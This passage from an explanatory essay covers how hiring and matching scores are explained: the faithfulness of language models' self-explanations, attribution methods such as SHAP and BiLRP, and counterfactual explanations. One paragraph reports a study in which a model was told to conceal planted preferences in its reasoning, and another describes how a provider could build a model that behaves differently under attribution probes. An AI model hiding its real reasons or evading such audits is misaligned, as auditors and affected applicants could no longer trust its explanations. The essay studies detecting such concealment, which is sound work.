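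Any added sentence might change the choice by drawing the model's attention to a profile. Rastogi therefore also tried an irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same profile, and then placed both sentences in the profile of an option the model had never mentioned. The table gives odds ratios for the largest experiment, which had three parts. A ratio above 1 means the first condition named in the heading changed the choice more often. The p-values, in brackets, are adjusted for the twelve comparisons.

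| Part of the experiment | Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, in the rejected profile | Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, in a profile never mentioned | Irrelevant sentence in the rejected profile against one never mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: three models, four options | 3.57 (0.021) | 2.83 (0.243) | 2.11 (0.349) |
| B: three other models, four options | 1.67 (1.000) | 3.25 (0.245) | 1.22 (1.000) |
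| C: same models as A, six options | 2.13 (0.149) | 4.40 (0.017) | 4.00 (0.0008) |

In part A, adding the missing fact to the rejected option moved the model's choice to that option more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. Only the fact moved the choice on 25 items, and only the irrelevant sentence did on 7, a ratio of 3.57 (95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). The stated reason may have mattered in some cases, but part A compared about 380 items, and on more than 90% of them the two sentences led to the same result.

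The result also did not clearly replicate. The ratio was 1.67 with three other models and 2.13 with the original models and six options. Neither was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Part B was too small to show whether the effect was absent or just undetected. Rastogi had designed the experiment to compare the fact with the irrelevant sentence at an option that was never mentioned. That comparison failed in part A and succeeded in part C only because of one model.

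In the strongest result, from part C, the same irrelevant sentence, which did not supply the missing fact, changed the choice four times as often when added to the rejected profile as when added to one the model had never mentioned. The rejected profile is usually the runner-up, so any change to it may be enough to alter the outcome. For the same reason, a tester who adds a line about leadership to a résumé and sees a language model's rating rise should also try adding an irrelevant line.

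Rastogi raises two further doubts. First, the inserted facts and the irrelevant sentences differed in how natural they sounded. In the one-third of items where this difference was smallest, the part A ratio fell to 2.00, which could have been due to chance. Second, an early version of the software misread the model's answer in 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, enough to produce six significant results instead of four. He concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions.

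### Do the model's reasons help anyone predict it?

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations, the reasons a language model gives for its own answers, comes from a prediction test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that earlier tests relied too much on tricking models with hidden cues, or on catching mistakes in their reasoning. More capable models fall for fewer tricks and make fewer mistakes, so those tests detect less and less whether or not the explanations have improved. Mayne and colleagues instead measure what a reader gains from an explanation:

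NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the reader's errors that the explanation removes. In the toy example, the reader's accuracy without a rationale was 2/3. The service's sentence lowered it to 1/3, an NSG of −1, and the sentence about the gap raised it to 1, an NSG of 1.

However, the NSG depends on which files are tested. A fourth file, with leadership added and the gap removed, would score 80 and make the shortlist. A reader with no rationale would again guess that it misses, and so would be right about two files out of four. A reader of the service's sentence would correctly expect it to make the shortlist, but for the wrong reason, the added leadership. She would also be right about two out of four, so the sentence's NSG would rise from −1 to 0 even though the sentence would be no more accurate.

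Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income, moral dilemmas and whether an employee would soon leave a company. The cases in each pair differed in at most two features. Each model answered the first case and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.

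The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the predictors' errors.

To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models have no access to the processes behind their answers and so are unlikely to introspect. The result is evidence against a strong form of that argument. Some models may have benefited from seeing their own earlier reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models don't produce any, and their own explanations also had a small advantage.

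The advantage is small, though. For GPT-5 models, the NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations. Across the five families, other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. This is mildly encouraging for services that use a separate model to write the rationale, because it suggests that a good guess about the reasons can be informative. But the other models in this experiment were similar language models that had reached the same answer independently. A model trained on clicks or job applications may rely on patterns that no language model would guess.

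Depending on the model, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, which Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. With the genders reversed, it swerved into the men. NSG was 6.0% across the moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on a diabetes dataset.

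An earlier paper, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), cites work by Chen and colleagues in which people found self-explanations very convincing, but how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it predicted the model. The paper also warns that people predicting the model may rely on their knowledge of the world and ignore the explanation. Mayne and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing each prediction with one made without the explanation. But their readers were language models, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations would improve a rejected applicant's predictions as much.

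### Why the tests disagree

These results conflict largely because the tests measure different things. Karvonen and Marks looked at the decisions that race or gender had changed, and found no acknowledgement of that influence in any of them. Mayne and colleagues averaged over thousands of pairs, most of which depended on other factors. If race changes 4 decisions in 100, leaving race out of the explanations lowers a reader's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, even when every test pair differs in race. The same set of explanations could therefore help readers on average while hiding the influence that matters most under anti-discrimination law.

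Deletion tests can also mislead when inputs interact. In the toy case, removing either the skill match or the job-title match lowers the score by 30 points, but removing both lowers it by 40, not 60, because each single deletion counts the shared 20-point bonus in full. A deletion test can even reject a true rationale. Suppose another formula gave 20 points for having a degree, a certificate or both. If an applicant had both, removing the degree would not change the score, although the degree alone would have earned the points. Sun notes the same weakness in explanations that score words one at a time, since they miss evidence that only counts in combination.

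The remedy is to vary inputs together, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with their artificial freelancer profiles. They found that inadequate experience lowered Gemini's rating by up to 2.25 points on its ten-point scale, while a poor match in skills lowered it by at most 0.69. If Gemini's written explanations usually put skills first, they would misdescribe its behaviour. But the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of attributes, and real résumés contain far more attributes than these profiles did.

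Edits can also create files that no real person would submit. Deleting ten years of work from a résumé may leave a gap, a manager who seems very young, or a reference from an employer no longer listed. The model's response to such a file may reveal little about its response to the original. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that language models can react to a missing comma, refuse to answer when a text looks strange, or keep predicting from general knowledge after the relevant words are removed. Mayne and colleagues avoided artificial edits by comparing real records, but their pairs could differ in two features at once, which makes it harder to tell which feature mattered.

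Herrewijnen and colleagues go too far in concluding that existing edit-based tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. Repeated runs can measure how much a model's answers vary when nothing is edited, and in the freelancer experiment only 2.48% of pairs received different ratings across three runs. Irrelevant edits can show how much any change disturbs the model, and Rastogi's experiment is valuable mainly because it included them. Several of the objections also matter little for a two-tower model that calculates the same score every time from the same file.

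Outside a toy model, even a careful test has no known correct answer to compare with, so critics such as Parcalabescu and Frank have argued that these tests measure only whether a model's statements and behaviour are consistent. One way to create a known answer is to plant a reason in the model. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour particular attributes, and either to conceal this in its reasoning or to state it openly. Their method detected 34 of the 40 concealed preferences and correctly excluded all 40 stated ones. This is good evidence that the method finds hidden influences, at least when they come from a plain instruction. Biases acquired in training may be weaker and more entangled with legitimate reasons.

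### What a pass is worth

Passing a deletion test shows that the cited input affected this score under this particular edit. It doesn't show whether that input had the largest effect, whether other inputs also mattered, or whether the text generator had any information about how the score was calculated. Most hiring models give some weight to skills, so a generator that praised everyone's skills would pass repeatedly without any information about the calculation.

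A failure can be more informative if the tester has ruled out interactions and side effects of the edit. In the toy model, leadership isn't an input, so it's false to tell any applicant that a lack of leadership lowered their score. In a learned model, a line about leadership might raise a manager's score a good deal but leave a junior programmer's unchanged. To find out whether a service's rationales are reliable, a tester therefore has to sample many kinds of jobs and people, and repeat the tests when the service changes its model or prompt.

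Averages are also weak evidence about a single message. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure can't provide the guarantees that safety-critical uses need, and a correlation of 0.75 across 30 questions can't either. A service could accurately report that deleting the cited skills lowered the score in all 10,000 files, but the applicant would still not know about the 15 points, because nobody had tried removing the gap.

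## Can an opaque score be divided among its inputs afterwards?

Attribution methods divide a score, or its difference from a reference score, among all of the model's inputs, not only those a rationale cites. The reference score is the model's output for a reference input called the baseline, and a different baseline can give a very different division.

### Dividing the applicant's 65 points

In the toy formula, s = 40 + 10A + 10B + 20AB − 15C, the 20-point bonus depends on skills and job title together, so it isn't obvious how to divide it between them. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides it by adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much each one changes the score.

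The baseline is someone with no skill match, no title match and no gap, who scores 40. The skill match adds 10 points if it comes before the title match and 30 if it comes after, because it then also triggers the bonus. Each case occurs in three of the six possible orders, so the skill match gets (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points. The title match gets 20 in the same way, and the gap subtracts 15 in every order. The total is 25, the difference between 40 and 65.

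The general formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For skills, S can be empty, the title, the gap, or both:

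φ(skills) = ⅓ × 10 + ⅙ × 30 + ⅙ × 10 + ⅓ × 30 = 20

Now suppose the baseline is an outside applicant of the kind who usually makes the shortlist, with both matches, no gap and a score of 80. The two applicants have the same skills and title matches, so each of those inputs gets 0, and the gap gets −15.

Both divisions are correct. The first shows what raised the applicant's score above that of someone with neither match, and the second why she scored lower than someone who would have got in. The second is closer to what she wants to know. A service could truthfully tell her that her skills added 20 points to her score or that they made no difference, so it has to say whom it is comparing her with.

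*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which brought Shapley values into wide use for explaining models. SHAP commonly uses a whole population as its baseline. Suppose half of all outside applicants match on skills, half match on title, a fifth have a gap, and these facts are unrelated. The average score is then 52, and SHAP assigns the applicant +12.5 for skills, +12.5 for title and −12 for the gap. The gap now appears to lower the score by 12 points, although removing it would add 15, because the average applicant already loses 3 points to gaps.

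Lundberg and Lee proved that only one division meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the score, an input that doesn't differ from the baseline must get nothing, and if an input's effect is at least as large in a second model, whatever the other inputs are, its share must not be smaller there. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof applies only after someone has chosen v, the rule for scoring a file with some inputs missing. That rule includes the baseline, so the theorem doesn't determine whether the applicant's skills get +20 or 0.

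Recruiting software can easily omit the size and direction of each input's effect, and the baseline it is measured against. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck tested a simplified list of "important features" on a mock recruiting dashboard. Beside the top candidate, it listed expected salary and work experience without any of these details, so a recruiter couldn't tell from the list whether the salary had helped or hurt.

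The computation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Three yes-or-no inputs make eight files to score, and thirty make more than a billion. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute, so no known method computes them quickly in general. The original SHAP approximations therefore assume that the inputs are independent and that the model is roughly linear, and neither assumption is safe for a résumé.

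### Local surrogates and gradients

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes LIME, another popular method, as fitting a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour near one case. If the simple model is a weighted sum, its weights serve as the attributions.

The result depends on the size of the neighbourhood. If it contains only the applicant's file and the three files that differ from hers in one input, the fitted sum is 20 + 30A + 30B − 15C. This is exact for those four files, but it gives 5 points to someone with a gap and neither match, whose actual score is 25. If the neighbourhood contains all eight possible files with equal weight, the fitted sum is 35 + 20A + 20B − 15C, which gives the applicant 60 points instead of 65.

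Gradient methods measure how fast the score changes when an input changes very slightly. An applicant either has the job title or doesn't, but a program can still put B = 0.99 into the formula. At the applicant's file, the slope is 30 for skills, 30 for title and −15 for the gap, and these slopes don't add up to her score.

Integrated gradients repairs this by averaging the slope along a straight path from the baseline b to the file x, then multiplying by the distance:

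IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average slope for input i along the path)

From the 40-point baseline, the slope for skills rises steadily from 10 to 30. Its average is 20, the same as the Shapley value, although the two methods can differ with other formulas.

| Method and comparison | Skills | Title | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, against neither match and no gap (40) | +20 | +20 | −15 |
| Shapley, against a typical shortlisted applicant (80) | 0 | 0 | −15 |
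| Shapley, against the average applicant (52) | +12.5 | +12.5 | −12 |
| Local surrogate, nearest files only | +30 | +30 | −15 |
| Local surrogate, all files equally | +20 | +20 | −15 |
| Gradient at her file | +30 | +30 | −15 |

None of these rows contains an error. The methods give fairly similar results for the gap, which affects the score independently of the other inputs, but different results for skills and title, whose effects depend on each other.

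### A match is about a pair

A match score is also harder to divide because it depends on both the résumé and the job description. In a two-tower model, a phrase in the résumé affects the score only through the comparison with the job. The reason for a score is therefore often a link between a phrase in the résumé and a phrase in the job description.

Consider a very simple two-tower model that gives each phrase a list of two numbers and adds up the lists on each side. The job has "Python", with the list (2, 0), and "leads a team", with (0, 1). The résumé has "wrote data tools in Python", with (3, 1), and "captained a football club", with (−1, 2). The score is 7, and it divides exactly among the four pairs of phrases:

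| | "Wrote data tools in Python" | "Captained a football club" |
|---|---|---|
| "Python" | 6 | −2 |
| "Leads a team" | 1 | 2 |

An attribution to the résumé alone adds up each column, giving the Python tools 7 points and the football club 0. The club gained 2 points as evidence of leadership and lost 2 for having little to do with Python, but the total makes it seem irrelevant. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) makes the same point about models that match pictures with captions. Ordinary attribution can divide the similarity score among parts of the picture or among words in the caption, but it can't show which words go with which part of the picture.

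Second-order attribution estimates what two inputs contribute jointly. In the toy case, the joint part is the score with both matches, minus the scores with each match alone, plus the score with neither. For someone without a gap, that is 80 − 50 − 50 + 40 = 20, which is the bonus.

*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) shows that a score of the form u·v divides naturally over pairs of inputs. If each tower only multiplies its input by a table of numbers, the division is as simple as in the Python example. In real towers, the effect of one word depends on the words around it, so the paper introduces a method called BiLRP to divide their scores.

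BiLRP starts from one entry in a tower's final list of numbers and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides an artificial neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed, until it reaches the input. It repeats this for every entry in both lists. If Rᵢₘ is the share of entry m that goes to word i in the first text, and R′ⱼₘ the share that goes to word j in the second, the pair receives

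Rᵢⱼ = Σₘ Rᵢₘ R′ⱼₘ

Eberle and colleagues tested the method on a task with a known answer. They trained a network to count the matching digits in two random six-digit sequences. The network learned this almost perfectly, so a good explanation should link the digits that match. BiLRP did this better than three simpler methods, one of which didn't distinguish matching digits from non-matching ones at all.

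Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, ran a similar test on text. They trained a language model to count the nouns that two sentences shared, then compared the word pairs each method identified with the shared nouns. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, BiLRP scored 0.81, a simpler second-order method scored 0.62, and directly comparing the model's internal lists of numbers for each word scored 0.67. This is good evidence that BiLRP recovers much of a simple matching rule, but counting shared nouns is a much easier task than judging a career.

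Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended integrated gradients to pairs. ("Siamese" is a common name for two-tower models that use the same network on both sides.) They used a blank text as the baseline and adjusted the model so that a blank text scored zero with any partner. The contributions of all the pairs then add up to the score:

s(a, b) = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ

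A program can only approximate the averaging along the path, but the difference between the total and the real score shows the size of the error. BiLRP's totals also match the score in some simple networks, but in language models some of the score remains unassigned.

### Which word pairs drive similarity?

Vasileiou and Eberle applied BiLRP to 1,379 pairs of sentences from a standard similarity test. In the best-performing of three models, a large share of the similarity came from links between nouns, between nouns and verbs, and between nouns and a technical marker that separates pieces of text. In one weaker model, the strongest link was between the two sentences' markers, which mean nothing to a reader.

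On biomedical texts, two of three models relied mainly on matching identical words or close variants, such as "leukemia" with "leukemia" and "cancer" with "cancers". This worked well for similar texts but less well for dissimilar ones. A résumé that copies the vocabulary of a job advertisement might score higher for the same reason, though these experiments didn't use résumés.

*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies suggesting that similarity models don't take enough account of negation. Suppose an applicant writes that she has no management experience, and the model links "management" in her résumé with "management" in the advertisement. An attribution that reports this link describes the model correctly, but rewording it as "your management experience fits this job" would make a false claim about her.

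Möller and colleagues also asked how many word pairs are needed to account for a score. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, the largest 5% of contributions added up to 77% of the score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points. In many cases, these contributions added up to far more or far less than the score, and the many small ones made up the difference. To bring the standard deviation below 5%, they needed at least 78% of the word pairs. A rationale that names the strongest link between a résumé and a job can therefore be true and still give a poor idea of why the score was high or low.

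These methods also have practical drawbacks. Möller and colleagues' exact version requires a service to retrain its model, and their best adjusted model did slightly worse at the similarity task (a correlation with human judgements of 85.9 out of 100, against 87.6). If the service keeps scoring with the old model, the exact explanations describe a model that didn't score the applicant. An approximate version can be used on unmodified models, and Opitz and colleagues report that its results correlate well enough with the exact ones.

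BiLRP needs no retraining, but Vasileiou and Eberle took about two minutes per pair of sentences to run it on an older graphics processor. That was for lists of 768 numbers, the length ManpowerGroup uses. A service could store the job's half of the calculation and reuse it for every applicant. It would still have to summarise many results, since a 500-word résumé and a 300-word advertisement make 150,000 word pairs.

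It is also unclear what a "word" represents in these results. Möller and colleagues got accurate attributions with little computation only for the later layers of their best model, where each word's list of numbers already contains information from its neighbours. The choice of layer can also change the attributions. In one example, "poorly" lowered the similarity when they divided the score at a middle layer, but this effect disappeared at the output layer, where nearly all contributions were positive.

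### Do attention weights give the reasons?

Early person-job models offered a kind of explanation that took less computation. Qin and colleagues gave their model four attention mechanisms, which calculate weights for the requirements in a posting and the experiences in a résumé. The model combines the items according to these weights, and they presented the weights as a way to interpret its results. *Explainable person–job recommendations* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 85 studies from 2019 to 2025 and listed attention among the main techniques for explaining job matches.

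A weight measures how much of an item the model passes on, but not what the later calculation does with it. Suppose a model gives an applicant's last job a weight of 0.9 and an earlier job 0.1, and the later steps assign 0 points to the last job and 50 to the earlier one. The result is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 50 = 5 points, all from the job with the small weight. If both jobs are worth 30 points, the result is 30 however the weight is divided between them. Qin and colleagues' model also processes each text in both directions before it applies the weights, so a high weight on one word may reflect the words around it.

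Researchers have argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions since 2019, when Jain and Wallace reported in *Attention is not Explanation* that very different weights could often produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this doesn't make the weights useless, because whether they explain a prediction depends on what one expects of an explanation, and a fair test has to consider the whole model. Möller and colleagues cite both papers and conclude that attention weights alone can't explain a prediction.

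This seems right for match scores. Attention weights are part of the calculation, and they may help an engineer decide where to look. To find out whether a particular job on the résumé affected the score, she would still need a deletion test.

### Where attribution goes wrong

Correlated inputs make it unclear what "missing" should mean. Suppose half of all applicants have a gap, and they are exactly the applicants without leadership experience. If a method fills in missing inputs independently, the gap gets −7.5 points relative to the average applicant and leadership gets 0. If it instead fills them in with values typical of similar people, lacking leadership experience implies a gap, so the method splits the deduction equally and each gets −3.75. Lack of leadership then appears to have lowered the applicant's score, although the formula doesn't include it.

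The second approach has the advantage of avoiding unrealistic files, but its numbers reflect what an input reveals as well as what the model does with it. A service could use such a number to defend the false sentence about leadership.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report that when two inputs carry much the same information, retraining the same kind of model with a different random start can change which input ranks as more important. They report this instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their theorem concerns overall rankings of inputs, not the division of one person's score, and they accept that SHAP calculates correct Shapley values for each model. If the ranking changes because the model changed, each ranking may be true of its own model. They propose averaging over 25 or more models and reporting ties, which gives a steadier picture of the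 data but doesn't describe the single model that scored an applicant.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) makes the most serious objection. It considers methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, whose shares add up to the score's distance from the baseline. When a model simply adds up separate effects, these methods also credit each input with its own effect. The paper proves that, for reasonably flexible models, nobody can rely on such attributions to do better than random guessing at questions like "Would increasing this input raise the score?"

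Two models can attribute the same number of points to an input but respond differently when that input changes. Suppose an applicant has 10 years of experience and the baseline is 0 years. One model starts at 40 points and adds 2 a year, so she scores 60. Another also starts at 40, but adds 5 a year for the first 8 years and then subtracts 10 a year, which again gives her 60. In both models, experience gets an attribution of +20. Yet another year of experience would raise her score to 62 in the first model and lower it to 50 in the second. The attribution doesn't show this difference because it depends only on the scores at 0 and 10 years.

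The theorem requires inputs that can take many values, so it doesn't strictly apply to three yes-or-no facts, but attributions in the toy case can mislead in the same way. When the applicant is compared with the typical shortlisted applicant, skills get an attribution of 0. Losing the skill match would still lower the applicant's score by 30 points, so a reader would be wrong to take the 0 to mean that skills don't matter.

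The theorem is about the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues found similar failures in models trained on real data. They tested ten neural networks for each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether to raise or lower an input and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better than chance on images. The experiments didn't include match scores.

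A provider can also hide a penalty through its choice of baseline. If it compares the applicant with someone who also has a gap but matches on neither skills nor title, and who scores 25, the division is +20 for skills, +20 for title and 0 for the gap. Every number is correct, but the penalty for the gap doesn't appear. A dishonest provider could even build a model that detects the odd, half-empty files that attribution methods create and scores them with a harmless formula. Möller and colleagues warn that gradients can be deliberately misleading as well. An auditor should therefore choose the baseline herself and include realistic files in her tests.

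A correct attribution may also be impossible to put into words, because the entries in a two-tower model's lists have no plain names. Researchers can sometimes name an internal pattern, as Karvonen and Marks did for race and gender, but those two knew what they were looking for. An unnamed pattern that affects an applicant's score may not match any concept she would recognise.

### A definite question has a definite answer

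Defenders of attribution can accept most of this and reply that the methods disagree because they answer different questions. Once someone states the question and the baseline, they can say, the answer is definite. "Why did I score 15 points less than an outside applicant with the same skills and title but no gap?" has one correct answer in the toy case, and every reasonable method gives it. On this view, Bilodeau and colleagues have shown that people misuse attributions, not that the attributions are false. An attribution of +20 for experience is a true statement about the distance from the baseline, but it doesn't imply that another year of experience would raise the score.

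The reply works better for an auditor than for an applicant. An auditor can choose a baseline, record it and apply it to thousands of files, but an applicant usually gets a list of factors with no baseline and will naturally read "experience: +20" as advice. Even a carefully stated attribution explains only her 65 points, not her place in the ranking.

Opitz and colleagues suggest treating each method as a separate piece of evidence, not as the one true explanation. This is sensible for engineers looking for faults in a model, but less helpful to someone who needs one reason she can check or challenge.

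Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, much as a changed-input test does.

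## What would have changed the result?

The applicant wants to know what would have put her on the shortlist. A counterfactual explanation answers this without dividing up her 65 points, by stating a change in the inputs that would have led to a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that people should receive these explanations of automated decisions whenever they ask. In the paper's example, a lender turns someone down on an income of £30,000 and tells her that £45,000 would have been enough.

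### The smallest change that works

Many changes would alter a result, and most of them would tell the applicant nothing. A file describing someone else's career might score 90. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the file closest to the person's own that gets the wanted result. If x is her file, f the model and y′ the wanted score, a program searches for the file x′ with the lowest value of

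λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part grows as the score gets further from the target y′, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The program repeats the search with larger values of λ until the score is close enough to y′. Unlike training, this search keeps the model fixed and changes the file.

The distance d decides which change counts as the smallest. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

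where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, the typical gap between one person's value and the median. Dividing by it makes a change cheap if people often differ by that much. Adding plain differences instead of squares tends to concentrate the change in a few inputs, so the result fits into a sentence.

They showed how much the choice of distance matters with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. One student had an earlier grade average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. Under a distance that ignored the inputs' different scales, the closest file with an average prediction had an exam score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. For the same student and model, the formula above kept the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score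 to 34.9.

The formula doesn't suit every input. If a fifth of applicants have a gap in their work history, the median absolute deviation for gaps is zero, and the program would have to divide by zero. Someone would then have to decide by hand how large a change to count a gap as. The closest file with a different result may also be odd. With images, the search can end at a picture that looks the same to a person but gets a different label. The equivalent for a résumé might be one swapped synonym, which would accurately explain the model's result but baffle the applicant.

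A counterfactual is attractive because anyone who can run the model can check it with a changed-input test, without looking inside the model. The company can also keep most of its formula secret. Applicants usually can't run the model, so Wachter and colleagues suggest giving them, or an auditor they trust, a way to query it.

### A true answer she can't use

Of the eight possible files, only the one with both matches and no gap scores above 70. The applicant therefore has only one counterfactual of this kind: "Without the gap in your work history, you would have scored 80 and come second." It is true, but she has no recourse (a change she could make to get a better result), because the gap is in the past and her other two inputs are already at their best.

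The statement may still give her grounds for a challenge. If the gap was parental leave, she can object to losing points for it. If the service misread a date and she never had a gap, she can ask for a correction. The sentence about leadership would not have led her to do either. Wachter and colleagues treat understanding a decision, contesting it and changing the next one as separate aims. They also point out that a person who doesn't know which data mattered may have to check thousands of records to find the error that hurt her.

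A service that wants to offer recourse will leave out changes that nobody can make, but a person may need to know about those changes to object to the decision. Suppose the score needed were only 60, and a second applicant had the skills and a gap but no matching job title, giving her a score of 35. Adding the title alone would raise her score to 65, while removing the gap alone would raise it only to 50. If the explanation gave only the smallest change that works, which is the title, she would never learn that the gap lowered her score by 15 points. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that advice about what is easiest to change can conceal that a decision depended on something like race, and can mislead people into thinking that the outcome was in their control.

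For the two Black students in the law-school experiment's published examples, the closest file with an average prediction differed from their own in race as well as exam score, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. But race may still have mattered if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because a counterfactual covers only some of the inputs that affected the result.

An auditor can ask directly whether race or sex affected a decision. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a method that neutralises inputs standing in for protected characteristics and checks whether the decision changes. The auditor only needs to be able to query the scoring system. If the auditor treats a career gap as a stand-in for motherhood, neutralising it moves the applicant from fourth place to second. The method can't determine whether a career gap should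 count as a stand-in, so someone has to argue for that separately.

### When the result depends on other people

If the applicant on 70 withdraws, the applicant on 65 moves up to third and makes the shortlist, although nothing about her has changed. A shortlist of four or a penalty of less than 10 points for the gap would also have let her in. All three are true answers to what would have changed the result, but Wachter and colleagues' definition excludes them because it varies only the person's own data. She would want to know the size of the penalty if she meant to argue for a different rule.

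*Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) defines the problem formally. When k people can succeed, the score to beat is the k-th highest, so it depends on who else applies. Advice to reach a certain score is therefore a forecast about the next group of applicants.

The advice can also fail because several people follow it. Suppose the service tells five rejected applicants that 72 points would have been enough, and all five reach 72 for the next vacancy, where their rivals again score 88, 76 and 70. Only one of the five can get a place. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) studies this effect and proposes jointly choosing who should receive advice and what score to recommend. In its experiments, personal targets made the advice more likely to work but required more effort from people. A common target generally gave a better balance of effort and reliability when the required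 reliability was low to medium.

*Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) extends the problem to many people seeking help from many providers, each with limited capacity, and assigns people to providers to raise total welfare. This makes sense for a public training scheme, but it is harder to defend to an applicant who receives no advice because total welfare was higher if someone else got it. A simpler remedy would be for the service to test its advice on past shortlists and tell her, for example, that a score of 80 would have succeeded in 17 of the last 20.

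Even the "result" needs a definition when the output is a ranking. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites earlier work on exposure, which is based on the fact that recruiters pay far more attention to the top of a list. Moving from twelfth to fourth may matter a great deal even if neither place leads to an interview.

Recent work on recommender systems examines what would have changed an item's position in a ranking. In *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026), a counterfactual is a set of past interactions whose removal pushes the top recommendation out of the first K places. A job seeker might learn that without two clicks on warehouse jobs, a night-shift vacancy would have disappeared from her list. *Why This, Not That?* (2026) compares two items and looks for the smallest set of entries in the user's profile whose removal would make them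 swap places.

Both methods suit job seekers better than applicants. A job seeker who learns that two clicks put a vacancy at the top of her list can ignore the vacancy, or delete the clicks if the site allows it. When an applicant asks why a rival ranked above her, the answer depends on the rival's file as well as her own. The service can tell her what change to her own file would have reversed the order, but a fuller answer might reveal private facts about the rival.

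Dating makes this problem worse. In the model from *Fair Reciprocal Recommendation in Matching Markets* (2024), two people match only if each applies to the other. Suppose Ana would apply to Ben with probability 0.8, he would apply to her with probability 0.1, and the two choices are independent. The chance of a match is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If Ana were certain to apply, it would rise only to 0.10, but if Ben's probability rose to 0.5, it would be 0.40. A change in Ben's preferences would have made the most difference, but telling Ana about them would invade his privacy, and she couldn't do much with the information.

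### Who chooses the change?

Even when a result depends only on one person's data, any of several changes might have changed the result, and somebody has to choose which to report. Barocas and colleagues argue that this seemingly technical choice involves judgements about people's lives.

One of these judgements is how to compare different kinds of change on a single scale. Suppose a borrower would qualify with either $7,000 more income or one more year in her job. If a lender's distance formula treats $5,000 as equal to a year of employment, the extra year is the smaller change, and the lender recommends that. If another lender's formula treats $10,000 as equal to a year, that lender recommends the higher income. Barocas and colleagues use these two rates to show that a scale taken from each lender's data is fairly arbitrary. The borrower cares about the time, effort and money each change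 would take, and these differ from person to person.

The effect of changing an input also depends on how the borrower changes it. She might raise her income by changing jobs, but that would reset her length of employment to zero and could get her next application rejected. If she waited for a raise instead, both inputs would improve, and she might need less income than the lender had told her. She wouldn't learn this from a statement that mentions only income. She may also have reasons to change jobs that the lender doesn't know about, such as better health insurance.

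Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals and letting the person choose. *Local Stability of Rankings* (2026) goes further and aims to describe a broad range of changes, including combinations, without deciding in advance how hard each one is to make. Offering a range is better than presenting one change as objectively the smallest, and an interactive tool would be better still. But every answer reveals something about the model. Someone who knew the general form of the toy formula could work out every number in it from five queries. Barocas and colleagues doubt that companies worried about secrecy will allow much exploration.

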